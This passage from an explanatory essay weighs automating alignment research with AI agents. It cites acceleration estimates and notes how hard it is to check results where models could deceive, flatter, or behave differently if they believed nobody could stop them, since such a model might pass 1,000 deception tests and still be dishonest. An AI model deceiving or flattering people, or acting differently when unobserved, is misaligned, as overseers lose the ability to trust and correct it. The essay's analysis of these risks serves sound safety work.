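The choice is hardest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can measure progress well on some of its problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could measure deception and flattery on benchmarks, and Wen's team could score weak-to-strong training against known answers. For other problems, researchers cannot safely or directly observe the important outcome, such as how a very capable model would behave if it believed nobody could stop it.

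The case for automating this work is that alignment research may fall further behind if it waits for human approval while agents speed up the development of more capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that its relevance to more complex work is unclear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

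The same pattern is a reason for caution, because if agents improve fastest where success can be scored, automation will help capability research more than the parts of alignment research that have no score. In those parts, many plausible papers could make people confident in an unsafe system. The risk depends largely on whether people can check an alignment result with far less effort than it took to produce. They often can when the result is a proof or a better score on a hidden test. Checking is much harder when an agent has run 1,000 tests for deception, found no sign of it and concluded that the model is honest, because the model might still fail a test that nobody thought to run.
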